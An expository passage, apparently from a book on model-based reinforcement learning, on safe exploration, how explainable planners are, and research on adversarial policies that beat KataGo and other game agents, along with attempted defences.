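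Models can also make exploration safer, since an agent can reject an action if the model predicts damage. An agent with an exact model can do this without taking the risk, but an agent that has to learn its model needs evidence. After 20 trials of an action without damage, it can be 95% confident only that the chance of damage is below about 14%. Lowering this limit to 1% takes about 300 trials without damage, unless the agent can use what it knows about similar actions.

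A planner's calculations can also explain its choice. In the three-state example, the planner went right because it calculated that going right was worth 8.1, given a 0.8 probability of reaching R, while going left was worth 4.5. The same calculation shows that it would have gone left if leaving R had earned less than 5. A stored policy that has learned only to go right contains none of these figures, although a person with a separate model could work out the likely consequences of its actions.

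How useful such an explanation is depends on the model. A plan's steps are readable if they are chess positions, or if the model can turn its latent states back into images, as Dreamer's can. MuZero's latent states need not resemble anything a person would recognise. AMI Labs' *Real World. Real Intelligence* describes world models that learn abstract representations of sensor data, so people would need a way to decode their plans. Many plans also end in a stored value estimate. Someone who asks why AlphaZero chose a line of play can follow the moves to the last position in the tree, but the only reason available there is the network's score.

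### Attacks on KataGo

Go is a good test of these arguments. KataGo searches with the exact rules and has an explicit objective, and it is far stronger than any human, so an observer would expect it to beat a weak player. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* describes adversaries trained to beat KataGo. They learned by playing a fixed copy of it, and they could run its network on any position but could not see its weights.

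The first adversary won 99.9% of its games against KataGo's network playing without search, by getting it to pass too early. It was trained with 0.13% as much computation as KataGo. After adding a rule against early passing, the researchers trained a second adversary with 14% as much computation as KataGo. This adversary got KataGo to form a large ring of stones and then captured the ring. It won consistently even when KataGo searched, although it lost to human amateurs.

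| KataGo's simulations per move | Adversary's win rate | Games |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 100% | 1,000 |
| 4,096 | 97.3% | 1,000 |
| 1 million | 82% | 50 |
| 10 million | 72% | 50 |

More search reduced the adversary's win rate but did not stop it from winning. Ten million simulations can take over an hour per move on a powerful home computer. The last two rows are based on so few games that the difference between them could be chance, but the overall decline in the adversary's win rate is clear. Another team found a similar pattern in a copy of AlphaZero, where an adversary won 90% of games when the program did not search and 65% when it used 800 simulations.

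KataGo typically estimated its chance of winning at more than 99% for most of the game, often until one move before it lost the ring. An explanation of its moves would have shown a confident plan based on a false estimate. Human observers, however, learned to predict the failure. A Go expert on the research team studied the adversary's games and then, without computer help, won more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot online. The expert also won after giving the bot a nine-stone head start.

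When the adversary looked ahead, it crudely predicted that KataGo would play moves straight from its network, without searching. An adversary that simulated KataGo's search exactly did no better in tests where KataGo used up to 128 simulations, so in these games knowing the stored policy was enough to exploit the planner built on it.

The result is evidence against the claim that a correct model and an explicit objective are enough to predict outcomes. It also gives limited support to Millidge's view of planners. KataGo's surprising behaviour came from its network's errors in unusual positions, and more search brought its results closer to what we would expect from its objective. However, Millidge is mainly concerned about powerful search with a flawed objective, and Go is not a test of that because winning is exactly what KataGo's designers wanted.

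### Attempts to defend KataGo

From December 2022, KataGo's developers started a small fraction of its training games, at first 0.08%, from positions in which the ring attack was under way. The original adversary soon stopped winning, but after further training it used a slightly different version of the attack to win 47% of games against an updated network with 4,096 simulations.

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested this defence on later networks and tried two others. In one, they alternated nine times between training an adversary and training KataGo to resist it. In the other, they replaced the usual convolutional network, which combines information from small neighbourhoods of the board, with a transformer, which can relate distant points directly. They then trained new adversaries against each defended program. The table shows the results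 with 65,536 simulations per move. The figure for the December 2023 network comes from *Beyond the Board*, an account of the same research by the non-profit FAR.AI.

| Defended program | New adversary's win rate |
| --- | --- |
| KataGo, December 2023, trained on attack positions | 27% |
| KataGo, May 2024, trained on more attack positions | 56% |
| KataGo after nine rounds of attack and defence | 42% |
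| Transformer program | 78% |

All the defences in the table failed against a new attack, even with far more search than KataGo needs to be superhuman. The adversaries were trained differently, so the results can't be used to rank the defences. The transformer program was weaker, but it still played at the level of top humans with half as much search. Since changing the type of network didn't remove the weakness, Tseng and colleagues suspect that it comes from self-play training, in which a program faces only opponents that choose moves the same way it does.

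Deeper search did stop some attacks. The program from the nine-round defence lost 81% of games to one adversary when it used 512 simulations, but only 4% when it used 4,096. Another adversary won 91% of games against the December 2023 network with 512 simulations by getting it to give away two stones for no reason, and this adversary also did worse against deeper search. A reader's comment on *Beyond the Board* suggests that the attacks push the disaster too many moves ahead for the network to detect. This would explain why deeper search helps, but the reader is guessing from how the games look.

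Tseng and colleagues found that defending against a fixed attack takes little computation. In the nine-round defence, training the adversaries took 18 times as much computation as training KataGo to resist them. However, each defence works against the known attacks but generalises poorly to new ones, even when a human would hardly notice the difference.

In *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games*, Ju, Wu and colleagues (2024) combined convolutional and transformer layers and reduced the estimated chance that the ring attack succeeds from 70% to 24%. They measured this on 24 existing games played by the original adversary. The improvement suggests that the network recognises rings better, but only a test against a newly trained adversary could show whether the program is hard to beat.

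### Attacks on other agents

Stored policies are exploitable too. In an experiment reported in *Reinforcement Learning: From Algorithms To Foundation Models* (2026), a newly trained opponent in a two-player fighting game learned to beat every policy it faced more than half the time. Some of these policies had trained against a varied population of opponents, which Tseng and colleagues recommend trying in Go. This training made them harder to exploit, but people could still beat them fairly consistently with simple tactics, such as defending and kicking low at the right moment.

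*Unsound Search with Policy and Value Networks* (2026) compares agents for the card game *Legends of Code and Magic*. Agents that were closely matched against each other differed by 28 percentage points when each played an opponent trained to exploit it. The paper attributes the better result to search, which agrees with the trend in Go. However, each agent faced only one exploiter, so part of the gap could be chance.
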